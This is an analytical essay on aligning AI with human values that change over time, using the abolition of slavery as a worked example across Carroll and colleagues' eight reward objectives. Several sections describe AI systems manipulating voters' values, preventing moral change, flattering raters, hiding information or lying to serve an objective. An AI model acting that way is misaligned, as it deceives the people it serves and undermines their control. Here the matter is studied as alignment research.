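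On most questions, an AI that helps one adult for a few years may not go far wrong by assuming that her θ is fixed. An AI that serves a whole public for decades would go wrong even if no adult ever changed, because the public would come to consist of different people. Protest may have much of its effect on those who are still growing up. Gethin and Pons cite research by Hungerman and Moorthy on the first Earth Day, a day of environmental demonstrations across the United States in 1970, which found that it increased long-run support for environmental protection only among people who had been of school age at the time. An AI that surveyed adults before and after Earth Day would probably have found no effect.

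## Whether one fixed reward function can contain a change of values

A defender of fixed preferences can accept that people came to vote, speak and feel differently but deny that θ changed. The defender would say that one fixed function of people's circumstances can describe everything they did, and that anyone who thinks the function changed has left out a circumstance.

### Stable tastes and changed circumstances

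In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists Stigler and Becker argued that tastes hardly change over time or differ between people. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. When behaviour changes, they look for a change in prices or incomes, defined broadly enough to include the time, skill and knowledge people need to get what they want.

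In their model, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce what they really want. Suppose a woman values each unit of musical appreciation at 4 and an hour of tennis at 8. As a novice, she gets one unit from an hour of music, so she plays tennis. After some lessons she gets three units, worth 12, so she listens to music instead. Her choice has changed, but she still values each unit of appreciation at 4 and an hour of tennis at 8.

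Fixed preferences can explain part of abolition. Compensating the slave owners cost nearly £1 for every person in the United Kingdom. If Britain had still ruled the American colonies, the cost might have been twice as large. A man who had always been willing to pay £1.50 to end slavery would have opposed abolition at the higher cost and supported it at the lower one.

Stigler and Becker's theory also makes testable predictions. Older people have more knowledge suited to the old ways and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones, so they should change less than the young even if both want the same things. The theory attributes fashion to a stable taste for social distinction. That taste should affect what people do in public much more than how they vote in secret, so it doesn't explain the swing in Swiss men's votes between 1959 and 1971 well. Someone could reply that a man likes to feel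 up to date even when nobody is watching, but with enough replies of that kind, the theory would fit any result.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. They think it is useful because economic theory restricts how prices and incomes affect behaviour, whereas a change in tastes could explain anything.

In *Preference Change* (2023), the philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli accept that many changes in preference are superficial. If you learn which lottery ticket will win, you will start to prefer that ticket, but only because you already wanted to win. They argue that fundamental preferences, which do not rest on any others, can change too. Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by a stable taste for euphoria that becomes harder to satisfy with use. But heroin alters the brain, and it would be surprising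 if it left every fundamental preference unchanged.

Information can also change fundamental preferences. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, someone who loves social events loses the taste for them after a letter brings news of a death. The news changes her preference without giving her any reason to think that parties are worse than she had believed. The diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* could have affected people either by correcting a false belief about the trade or by making them care about its victims. So an AI that saw someone change after learning a fact could not conclude that θ had stayed the same.

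*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) compares three accounts of why people's preferences change. One allows only for new information, another also allows people's prior beliefs to change, and the most general also allows their fundamental desires to change. The general model can fit anything the narrower ones can, which Stigler and Becker would consider a flaw. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that economists who insist on stable tastes may have to invent hidden goods and beliefs that are just as arbitrary.

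### Turning a changing reward into a fixed one

Carroll and colleagues prove a result that does not depend on any facts about people. Suppose designers using the changing-reward model have chosen an objective (the rule for which θ scores each step), and it gives a score to every complete history. There is then an ordinary decision problem, with one fixed reward function, that has exactly the same best policies. The proof shows how to build it:

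1. Redefine the state as a record of everything so far, including every earlier situation, every θ and every action by the AI.
2. After each step, add the latest action, situation and θ to the record, with the same probabilities as in the original problem.
3. Pay nothing until the end, then pay the score that the objective gives to the complete record.

Any policy produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both problems, and each history earns the same total reward in both. Every policy therefore has the same expected total reward in both, so the same policies are best in both. The reward function stays fixed while the public's values change because it scores histories that include those changes.

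This settles little. Suppose, for example, that an AI can show or hide a petition to abolish an institution in each of three months. The public at first wants to keep the institution, but seeing the petition for one month permanently converts it to favoring abolition. Each month of showing the petition is worth −1 to a public that wants to keep the institution and +1 to one that wants to abolish it. Hiding the petition is worth 0 to either, so hiding it for all three months scores 0 on any of the three objectives below.

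| Which θ scores each month | Score for showing the petition every month | Better policy of the two |
|---|---|---|
| The θ at the start | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 | Hide |
| The θ when the month begins | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | Show |
| The θ at the end | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Show |

The proof supplies a fixed reward function for every row, but only some of these functions would have the AI hide the petition. It would also supply one for an objective that rewarded the AI each time the public gave up a demand. So, as Carroll and colleagues say, designers can always turn their objective into a fixed reward function, but the proof cannot help them choose the objective.

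The construction also has to cover a very large number of possible records. If θ has two possible values and the AI has three possible actions each month, there are more than four billion after a year. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) looks for conditions under which a much shorter summary of the past is enough. For the middle row of the table, the AI needs to know only the current situation and the current θ.

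Some rules for an AI fall outside the theorem because they concern probabilities rather than histories. In the news feed example from earlier, the public's monthly chance of turning to abolition was 5% if the AI did nothing, 10% if it promoted the petition and 2% if it hid it. Suppose the designers require the AI to leave that chance at 5%. Promoting with probability 3/8 and hiding with probability 5/8 satisfies the rule, since 3/8 × 10% + 5/8 × 2% = 5%, but always promoting or always hiding breaks it. However histories are scored, the mixture can't do better than both of these, because its expected score is a weighted average of theirs. One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare includes such a constraint.

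In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared seventeen other ways of stating goals. They found that every one fails to express some objectives, except for one that ranks all policies directly.

### Putting θ in the state

A simpler version of the reply adds only the current θ to the state. Designers then write one reward function, R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′), instead of separate functions for a public that accepts slavery and one that rejects it. Here s′ and θ′ are the values of s and θ after the step. Carroll and colleagues answer that this proposal could mean two things.

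It could mean scoring each step by the θ people have at the time. This is the middle row of the table, so it is a substantive choice, and it gives an AI a reason to make people easier to please. Suppose a public that demands abolition rates an AI's work at 2 a month while slavery lasts. The AI could spend a month persuading the public to accept slavery, which would score −10, and then score 6 a month once the public is content. Over five months, persuasion scores −10 + 24 = 14, while leaving the public alone scores 10. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two possible θs and no way back from the second. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change if the second θ allows a higher average reward than the first ever could.

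Alternatively, the proposal could leave open how R should combine θ and θ′. The designers would then still have to make the whole decision, but with worse notation. A separate reward function for each θ lets them ask how people who have not been manipulated would judge a future in which manipulation has made them happy, which they cannot ask using a function that only records how people feel at the time.

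Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a true reward function that already weighs all her past and future selves correctly and could therefore settle the matter. Even if she had one, they think nobody could learn it, because that would take either a complete theory of human bias or a person who gives unbiased answers. Current methods can go wrong on much easier questions, for instance by inferring that a bad chess player is trying to lose.

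### When behaviour fits both accounts

Designers who let θ change still need to know when it has changed. Suppose 10% of the public openly supports abolishing an institution in January and 60% does in December. Perhaps half the public changed its mind, or perhaps 60% wanted abolition all along and five in six of them hid it in January. If both accounts predict the public record equally well, then by Bayes' rule an AI that gave a probability of 0.7 to a real change of mind before seeing the record would still give it 0.7 afterwards, and more data of the same kind would not help. The truth could also be a mix, with some people changing their minds and others revealing views they had hidden.

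This is a problem of identifiability, and it has troubled economists for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which the reward for each option is set to the logarithm of the probability that the person chooses it. This fits anybody's choices perfectly. In the standard model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to its reward, so rewards of log 0.1 for rejecting the institution and log 0.9 for accepting it produce probabilities of exactly 10% and 90%. If the probability of rejection is 60% in December, the function can use log 0.6 and log 0.4 for that month. A fixed function that includes the date can therefore fit the whole year perfectly, but it doesn't predict what will happen next January.

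Two different rewards can also predict the same behaviour until circumstances change. A woman who marches in every government parade may enjoy parades, or she may march so that the police will leave her alone. As long as marching protects her, both explanations fit. If the police stop checking who attends, she will keep marching only if she enjoys it. The 2026 second part of *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* explains that no method can distinguish two rewards using only behaviour that both would produce. But Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can narrow the possibilities to rewards that differ only by a constant.

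A secret ballot provides a second environment because it removes the penalty for speaking openly while keeping the question the same. A ballot held in January would show about 10% support if people later changed their minds and about 60% if they were hiding their views. Where a ballot is impossible, researchers can use a list experiment. They show one random group four harmless statements and another group the same four plus a statement supporting abolition. They ask each person only how many statements she agrees with, so nobody has to reveal which ones. If the first group averages 2.1, an average of 2.2 in the second means about 10% agree with the extra statement, and an average of 2.7 means about 60% do. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly nine percentage points, small enough to tell the two accounts apart.

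A secret ballot in December would show 60% support for abolition on either account, so the timing matters. Private measures also cannot distinguish a new value from one that people discovered by thinking, because a January ballot would show low support in both cases. Researchers could give a random sample the arguments in January and see how many came to favour abolition, but hearing the arguments might change the values being measured.

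Without such evidence, an analyst has to rely on assumptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that ambiguity can arise at every step when rewards vary over time, and one of its remedies is to assume that they seldom switch. That assumption is often sensible, but in the January example it would favour hidden support as the explanation before anyone had looked for it. Language models have a related problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), people's choices between pairs of answers only partly determine the reward that developers train a model to pursue.

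### Values missing from the list

An AI can also fail because the right θ was never among the possibilities it considered. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a particular θ after evidence e as

P(θ | e) = P(e | θ) × P(θ) / P(e).

If P(θ) is zero, Bayes' rule gives θ a posterior probability of zero after any evidence the AI thought possible. Suppose an AI considers whether the public wants to keep, reform or abolish an institution, and then three independent petitions for abolition arrive.

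| | Keep | Reform | Abolish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each petition appearing | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Starting probabilities without abolition | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After three petitions | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0 |
| Starting probabilities with abolition | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| After three petitions | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.878 |

An AI that starts out giving a one-in-a-thousand chance that the public wants abolition ends up 88% sure of it. If the AI never considers that possibility, it becomes 99% sure that the public wants reform, and each new petition for abolition makes it more confident of the wrong answer. That confidence is itself dangerous, because in the off-switch game a robot that is nearly certain has little to gain by waiting for people to correct it.

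Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers could find the possible θs by studying a varied enough group of people, assuming that somebody already holds each one. In 1787 this would have worked for opposition to slavery if the designers had studied enslaved people as well as free Britons. Designers could not use this method to find a value that nobody held yet.

Designers could instead give some probability to every reward function they can write in a general language. A function of basic facts, such as who touches whom and who objects, might penalise sexual harassment without containing the concept. Low starting probabilities may not be a serious obstacle. If each piece of evidence is nine times as likely under the new value as under the closest alternative, seven independent pieces outweigh a starting disadvantage of a million to one. But a longer list also contains more functions that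 fit the same evidence and differ only in situations nobody has faced, which makes the right function harder to identify.

The designers could also reserve some probability for "none of these". Suppose they give it 5%, reduce the starting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in proportion, and assume that an unlisted value would produce the petition half the time. One petition then raises "none of these" to 58%. The AI would conclude that its list was probably wrong, but it could not tell what to add or which plan the public would prefer, though it could at least stop and ask. The figure of one half is a guess, because nobody can say how likely a petition would be under an unknown value.

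Bayes' rule does not fix the probability that a newly proposed value should start with. Adopting the value may also count as a change in preferences. In one standard form of decision theory, Strohmaier and Messerli count a change in the possible outcomes as a change in fundamental preferences, even if the ranking of the old outcomes stays the same. By that definition, a movement that gives people a new concept can change their preferences even if they would have objected to the wrong as soon as anyone described it.

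### True claims and empty ones

The fixed function in Carroll and colleagues' theorem is very different from the θ in an assistance game. In the theorem, every θ is in the record and the AI can read it, so the AI has nothing hidden to learn. A defender could make θ both hidden and fixed by letting it stand for what a person would want after every possible history. But in the standard game the human knows θ from the start, so a Londoner in 1787 would have had to know how she would respond to every pamphlet, revolt and sermon of the next fifty years.

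Researchers can drop the requirement that a person knows θ, the fixed parameter of her reward function, and treat θ as a pattern of response. That pattern describes how her wants would develop, but it does not determine which of them an AI should serve. Saying that such a θ never changed is also empty, because the same would be true of a public that began by opposing slavery and ended by supporting it. A fixed θ therefore does not support the revelation view, which holds that people already had the values that protesters appealed to.

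A claim that values stayed fixed can be tested when it limits what else may have changed. One such claim is that Swiss men cared about fairness as much in 1959 as in 1971, and that only their beliefs about the effects of women voting had changed. If so, men who already had accurate beliefs in 1959 should have voted yes, and a survey at the time could have shown whether they did. The claim that protest creates values must be equally specific, because an AI that explained every surprising vote by a new θ would also fit any record and predict nothing.

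## Which values an assistant would serve during a campaign for abolition

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers could choose if they let θ change, mostly using small examples about one person. An invented example about slavery shows how much the results of these objectives can differ when a whole public changes its mind.

Suppose an AI assistant sets policy for a country's voters over ten periods of several years each. The country has slavery, and a campaign against it has begun. If the assistant leaves the voters alone, they keep their old values for five periods and hold new ones for the last five. The assistant can also hasten the turn, so that voters hold the new values from the first period, or prevent it for good. Neither costs anything. In each period the assistant either keeps slavery or abolishes it, and voters score the result:

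| | Slavery stays | Slavery ends |
|---|---|---|
| Old values | +10 | −10 |
| New values | −20 | +x |

The number x is how satisfied voters who hold the new values are after abolition. It might be 20 if they are proud of the reform, or 5 if they take it for granted and start demanding more.

To keep things simple, nothing happens by chance, and the law itself does not affect anyone's values. Where an objective gives the assistant no reason to influence voters, assume that it leaves them alone. The eight objectives then work out like this:

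| Objective | What the assistant aims for | Resulting law |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The highest total by the values voters held at the start | Slavery in all ten periods |
| Real-time reward | The highest total, judging each period by the values voters hold in that period | Abolition in all ten if x = 20, slavery in all ten if x = 5 |
| Final reward | The highest total, judging every period by the values voters hold at the end | Abolition in all ten if x = 20, slavery in all ten if x = 5 |
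| Natural shifts reward | The highest total, judging each period by the values voters would have held by then if the assistant had done nothing | Slavery for five periods, then abolition |
| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time total that leaves voters' values to develop as they would have anyway | Slavery for five periods, then abolition |
| Myopic reward | The highest score for the current period by current values, ignoring the future | Slavery for five periods, then abolition |
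| Privileged reward | The highest total by one set of values that designers chose in advance | Slavery or abolition in all ten, depending on their choice |
| ParetoUD | A policy at least as good as inaction by every set of values, which no other such policy improves on for one set without making it worse for another | Whatever law inaction would produce |

### Serving the values voters start with

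Ten periods of slavery score 100 under the old values, and ten periods of abolition score −100. An assistant that maximizes initial reward therefore keeps slavery throughout, including the five periods in which the voters rate it at −20. Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers can end up with this objective if they learn a model of someone's preferences and then train an AI to satisfy that model over a long period.

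In this example, the assistant has no reason to stop voters from changing their values, because they cannot overrule it. Suppose instead that voters would impose abolition as soon as their values changed. By the old values, leaving them alone would then score 50 − 50 = 0, while preventing the change would score 100. Letting voters overrule the assistant on the law would therefore give it a reason to interfere with their values.

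Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from the values they started with. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial values gets him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he now rates every further step at −10.

### Making voters easier to please

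Under real-time reward, the assistant keeps slavery while voters want it and abolishes it once they don't. The totals depend on how long voters hold each set of values:

| What the assistant does | x = 20 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hastens the turn | 10 × 20 = 200 | 10 × 5 = 50 |
| Leaves voters alone | 5 × 10 + 5 × 20 = 150 | 5 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 75 |
| Prevents the turn | 10 × 10 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

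The assistant should hasten the turn if x is above 10 and prevent it if x is below 10, so it favours whichever values are easier to satisfy. The −20 that voters with new values give to slavery doesn't affect this choice, because the assistant never makes them live with slavery. Even if they rated it at −2,000, the assistant would still prevent the turn if x were 5. A public that would go on to demand votes and land for the people it had freed would be harder to satisfy, so the assistant would have more reason to stop it from ever opposing slavery.

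Final reward has the same fault. If x is 20, the assistant abolishes slavery at once and ignores five periods of objections, since voters will approve of the whole history by the end. This scores 200. If x is 5, abolition throughout would score only 50, so the assistant prevents voters from turning against slavery and keeps it, which scores 100.

Final reward can also make influence worthwhile sooner. In the example where an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, doing so takes three steps to become worthwhile under real-time reward but only one under final reward. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate an answer after reading it. If the answer has changed their minds, their ratings reflect the change, so a chatbot can get high ratings by flattering people or hiding information.

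The result for real-time reward is an instance of a more general problem. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences people if their values develop differently from how they would have if it had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences people. The earlier result is their Theorem 1, which assumes that there are two possible θs, that θ cannot change back from the second to the first, that nothing happens by chance, and that θ changes only if the AI takes a particular action. Under these assumptions, real-time reward creates an incentive for influence if the second θ allows a higher average reward and the AI plans far enough ahead.

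The proof works because the AI can reach the change in a fixed number of steps, so it can lose only a fixed amount on the way. Its advantage afterwards grows with each step until it exceeds that loss.

For example, suppose voters would never turn against slavery by themselves, and changing their minds takes one period of unrest that scores −50. If x is 20, an assistant that plans over eight periods scores −50 + 7 × 20 = 90 by changing their minds and 8 × 10 = 80 by leaving them alone. If x is 11, each period after the unrest scores only 1 more than it would have otherwise, so changing their minds scores higher only if the assistant plans over at least 62 periods.

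The theorem does not apply directly to the original example, because there the voters turn without any help. Hastening the turn changes only the first five periods, so it can gain at most 5 × (x − 10), or 50 if x is 20, however far ahead the assistant plans. Preventing the turn changes every period after the fifth, so the gain grows with the length of the plan. If x is 5, the gain is 25 over ten periods and 475 over a hundred. So if moral change is coming anyway, an assistant that plans for the very long term can have much more to gain by stopping it than by speeding it up.

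### Waiting for voters to turn

Natural shifts, constrained real-time and myopic reward all lead to slavery for five periods followed by abolition, with a total of 50 + 5x. A defender might say this is what a public servant should do, since the assistant neither imposes its own view nor manipulates anyone. But the three would no longer give the same result if the assistant could affect voters without trying to. For example, in period two it might have accurate figures on how many people die on slave ships, and publishing them would turn voters against slavery by period three.

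Under constrained real-time reward, the assistant would have to withhold the figures, because publishing them would change how voters' values develop. Under natural shifts reward, it would have no reason either to publish or to withhold them. If it did publish, it would keep slavery until period six against the wishes of the actual voters, because it serves the values voters would have held without its influence. Under myopic reward, it would also have no reason to do either, but it would abolish slavery as soon as voters turned against it.

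The example also assumes that the law does not affect values, which is unlikely. For example, emancipation let people see that freed slaves would work. If early abolition would win voters over, the constraint could rule out early abolition as well as propaganda for it. Carroll and colleagues warn that the constrained objective may leave an AI able to do little more than nothing, as happens in most of their examples. They also point out that using either this objective or natural shifts reward means giving up on an AI helping people improve their values beyond where they would have gone by themselves.

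A myopic assistant can still do harm through influence, because it ignores later costs as well as later benefits. A myopic news feed may show clickbait that users enjoy today but that makes them distrust the feed tomorrow. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carroll and colleagues describe recommender systems that choose each video by its predicted effect on total viewing time in a session. They show that such a system ends up with the same policy as one that plans ahead if developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are good enough.

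### Choosing the right values beforehand

Privileged reward is the only one of the eight objectives that can end slavery in the first period whatever the value of x. If the designers choose the new values, abolition beats slavery in every period as long as x is above −20. But they have to choose correctly before the public has turned against slavery, and designers who grew up in a slaveholding society may well choose the old values. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's proposal to serve people's idealised values as a version of this objective. Under that proposal, designers would not have to name the right values themselves, but they would still need a reliable way to work them out.

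Good values also do not guarantee good methods. Suppose voters could overrule the assistant and x is 20. By the new values, waiting for voters to change their minds would score −100 + 100 = 0, and getting them to do so sooner would score 200. The assistant would then have a strong reason to change their minds, and nothing in the objective would rule out lying to them.

### Giving every set of values a veto

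ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable") is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow helpful influence without deciding whose values are right. A policy passes only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of values that people could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that no other improves on by one set of values without being worse by another.

This works well where people's possible selves agree that making some choice is better than making none. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher would each prefer their own career, but both of them and the present Taylor think either career is better than staying stuck. An AI may therefore encourage Taylor towards either one.

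The voters' two sets of values have no such common ground. Suppose slavery stays legal if the assistant does nothing. Inaction then scores 100 by the old values, and each period of abolition would lower that score by 20. Even one period of abolition would fail the test, so the assistant has to leave slavery in place for all ten periods, although this scores −200 by the new values.

*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD because ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in real situations. The paper's claim that inaction always meets the standard is slightly too strong, because in Taylor's case inaction is worse than the alternatives by everyone's values. But moral campaigns usually resemble the slavery example more than Taylor's choice. Some people benefit from the practice that campaigners want to end, so a rule that requires unanimous consent to change will protect it.

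### Including the enslaved

All of these scores come from voters. θ does not include the enslaved people, so the assistant could satisfy its objective perfectly without considering them. Yet enslaved people in the real British colonies had opposed slavery long before any campaign in Britain.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) asks whose values an AI should align with, and counts everyone whom the system affects, directly or indirectly, as a stakeholder. By that standard the example has left out the people with the most at stake. Including them could settle the matter in the first period. Suppose there is one enslaved person for every two voters, and that each enslaved person scores slavery at −50 and abolition at +50. While voters still hold their old values, the average score across everyone would be

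(2 × 10 − 50) / 3 = −10 for slavery, and (2 × −10 + 50) / 3 = +10 for abolition.

An assistant that served this average would abolish slavery at once, and it would matter much less when voters turned against it. The assistant would not need to forecast voters' values or decide which were better.

Including the enslaved is not enough by itself. If each of them opposed slavery only as strongly as each voter favoured it, scoring it at −10, the average would favour slavery wherever the enslaved were a minority. About 800,000 people were enslaved in Britain's colonies in 1833, and about 16 million lived in Great Britain. If everyone in Great Britain had still held the old values, abolition would have had the higher average only if each enslaved person's stake counted more than about 20 times as much as each Briton's. That is quite plausible, since most Britons stood to lose little more than cheap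 sugar. But an AI would need to know how much people cared, as well as which side they were on.

Current methods are poor at measuring which outcome is better for people on average. Developers usually ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then fit one set of scores to everyone's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as the utility of a "mythical user". Suppose 75 voters prefer slavery by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 25 enslaved people prefer abolition by 1. In the standard model of such choices, a number β sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. If β is 10, each voter picks slavery 88% of the time and the enslaved people almost never do. Slavery therefore wins 66% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Yet abolition would be better on average, because the enslaved people would gain 25 in total and the voters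 would lose only 15 (75 × 0.2).

An enslaved person can pick abolition at most 100% of the time, so the comparisons barely reflect how much more strongly that person feels. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can fully correct this if each person makes only one comparison. With β at 10, every method has cases where it achieves only about a fifth of the best possible average satisfaction. Other methods can still do better than the usual one.

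Many developers discard even more information by keeping only the majority's choice in each comparison and treating disagreement as noise, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. In the example, they would record that people prefer slavery. They would get the same result if they asked only voters, and no amount of extra data from voters would correct it.

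ParetoUD would not help the enslaved either. If their values were on the list, they could veto policies that were worse for them than inaction, but inaction would leave them enslaved. *Relative Principals* notes that a group shares fewer preferences as more people are included, so a longer list would make unanimous support for any change even harder to find.

### Comparing scores under different values

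Real-time and final reward both count 10 points from voters with old values the same as 10 points from voters with new ones. People's choices do not show whether this is right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind this kind of training, explains that comparisons reveal only the differences between rewards. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the scores themselves are typically known only up to an arbitrary constant added to all of them.

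Adding the same number to both scores can reverse the result. When x is 5, voters with new values score slavery at −20 and abolition at +5. Adding 15 to both scores gives −5 and +20. The difference is still 25, so voters would make the same choices between the two. But hastening the turn would now score 200 instead of 50, so the assistant should bring about the change it previously had reason to prevent.

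The other objectives avoid this problem because the assistant cannot influence voters to change which values are used for scoring. But if it were uncertain when values would change, natural shifts reward would average the scores from both sets of values, so using it would require knowing how strongly people felt under each.

Real-time reward can even favour influence that a person opposes both before and after it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both cases. Over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing the person at every step but the last totals 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Influence gets the higher total because it raises both scores by 20, but the person's choices could not reveal this increase because it leaves the gap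 between the two options unchanged.

Asking people to rate their satisfaction directly might provide a common scale, but people with different values may use the same numbers differently, and they could also exaggerate. If voters with old values said slavery was worth 30 a period to them, preventing the turn would score 300 and beat hastening it even when x was 20. Voters with new values could respond by rating abolition at 40, and neither side would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

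### What "doing nothing" would mean

Natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all depend on a no-action baseline. Carroll and colleagues assume that such a baseline exists but admit it is hard to define in practice. Researchers who study how social media algorithms amplify content have compared them with chronological feeds, random recommendations, rival algorithms and no platform.

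Suppose the assistant also runs the country's news feed. Voters might turn against slavery after three periods with a feed in date order, after five with last year's algorithm, and after eight with no feed, because the campaign would spread more slowly. Under natural shifts or constrained real-time reward, the designers' choice of baseline would then decide whether slavery lasted three periods, five or eight, even though it would look like a technical setting.

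*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses the world in which the AI never turned on as its baseline. This makes sense for a single new machine in a society that had managed without it. But if AI systems had taught voters at school, edited their news and drafted their laws for decades, nobody would know what those voters would have valued without AI. A baseline that excluded only the latest assistant would still include the influence of all the earlier ones.

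The baseline used to measure an AI's impact can also give it a reason to act harmfully. *Low impact agency* (2023) compares two common baselines. If the baseline is the state of the world when the AI started, the AI has a reason to stop changes that would have happened without it, such as the turn against slavery. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never acted, an AI that has already had an effect should try to undo it, even if that causes harm. For example, if slavery would otherwise have lasted until period six, an assistant that had abolished it in period two would have a reason to restore it until then.

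*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes another option, proposed by the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy, which uses an agent that always hands the decision to a human instead of imagining a world without AI. In this example, handing every decision to the voters would produce five periods of slavery and five of abolition. Under ParetoUD, the assistant would have to keep that split, because more periods of abolition would score worse by the old values and fewer would score worse by the new ones. But ParetoUD depends only on the totals, so it would also let the assistant free everyone for the first five periods and enslave them again for the last five.

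## How AI assistants affect the way people's values change

The assistant in the slavery example influenced voters only when doing so served its objective. Real assistants can change what people say they value even when doing so serves no objective, for instance by rewording a post or raising one consideration before another. An AI that learns θ from what people say may then be learning partly from its own effect on them.

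### Edits that lean one way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the voice and meaning of the original. They then used software to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics the edits shifted posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism, and the direction was similar across models from different companies. The edits did not always match the opinions the models gave when asked directly. The models described atheism favourably but tended to make other people's posts about it less favourable.

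A small bias in an AI's edits can grow as people respond to one another. Suppose everyone on a network starts with an opinion of 0.40, and their later opinions depend one-fifth on this starting point and four-fifths on what others seem to think. An AI edits every post, moving the opinion it expresses a tenth of the way towards 0.80. A single edit moves a post only from 0.40 to 0.44, but in Tsirtsis and colleagues' mathematical model, the average opinion eventually settles at about 0.51. The AI has the same effect as adding a person to the network whom everyone listens to and whose opinion never changes.

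An AI that inferred people's values from the edited posts would at first overestimate how much they were in favour. Later its estimate would be more accurate, because the edits had changed their opinions.

### An assistant that lags behind its user

An assistant can also hold people back by trying to suit them. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a user with a personal assistant that has no aim beyond fitting her. The model tracks three things, each a list of numbers:

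- V, the values she holds;
- M, the assistant's copy of her values;
- E, the values that would serve her best in her current environment.

At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, as the assistant learns about her. V moves a fraction w of the way towards E, as she learns from experience, and a fraction α of the way towards M, as her conversations with the assistant draw her back to its picture of her. (The full model adds random exploration and the influence of other people.)

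Now let E drift at a steady speed v. After a while, V and M move at that speed too, but behind E:

1. M moves only when it differs from V. To move v per step, it has to trail V by v/λ.
2. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by α × v/λ per step.
3. Her own learning has to cancel that pull and still carry her forward by v. If L is her distance behind E, then wL = v + αv/λ.

Rearranging gives

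L = (α + λ) / (λw) × v.

The table below shows the results for the paper's default settings of λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and a drift of 0.002 per step. The last column, calculated from the same equations, shows how long the user takes to recover from a single sudden change in E.

| Strength of the assistant's pull (α) | Distance behind the environment | Steps behind | Steps to close half the gap after a sudden change |
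|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 120 | 80 |

Even without an assistant, she is 20 steps behind, because people take time to learn. An assistant with a strong pull puts her six times as far behind.

She would have trouble noticing this. The assistant's copy of her values is 0.02 behind them in every row, so it seems to understand her equally well whether she is 20 steps behind or 120. In the model, people use an assistant less when it misjudges them, but with a gap of 0.02 she would still use it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the gap she could have taken as a warning.

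The lag grows if she also learns about the world through the assistant. If half of what she learns from experience reflects M instead of E, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18. The news feed that hid petitions would have this sort of effect.

One remedy is for the assistant to learn faster. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag at α = 0.5 from 0.24 to 0.08. But according to the paper, rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

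In the basic model, what the paper calls value lock-in is only a delay. If E stops moving, the user always catches up eventually, however strong the pull. For someone waiting to be freed, a long delay could be as bad as permanent lock-in.

### Where the best values come from

E comes from outside the model. It changes with technology, demography or sudden crises, and nobody in the population proposes or argues for it. The model therefore shows that assistants could make people slower to adapt to new conditions, but not that assistants would stop dissenters from creating new values, since it includes no dissenters who could do so.

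It scores dissent as a failure. In a slaveholding society that rewards people for accepting slavery, a planter would be close to E, and an early abolitionist would be badly adapted. Tomašev and colleagues say that they are not making ethical claims and that resistance can be morally necessary.

An extension lets the population affect the environment, E, by making institutions drift towards people's average values at a rate κ. If κ is 0.05, E moves at half the speed of the outside push when α is 0, and at a seventh of that speed when α is 0.5. The paper calls this double stagnation, because assistants slow people down and people then slow down their institutions. But people in this version can only slow change, so without the outside push, neither their values nor their institutions would move. Modelling a movement like the one against the slave trade would require a population that could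 pull E in a direction of its own.

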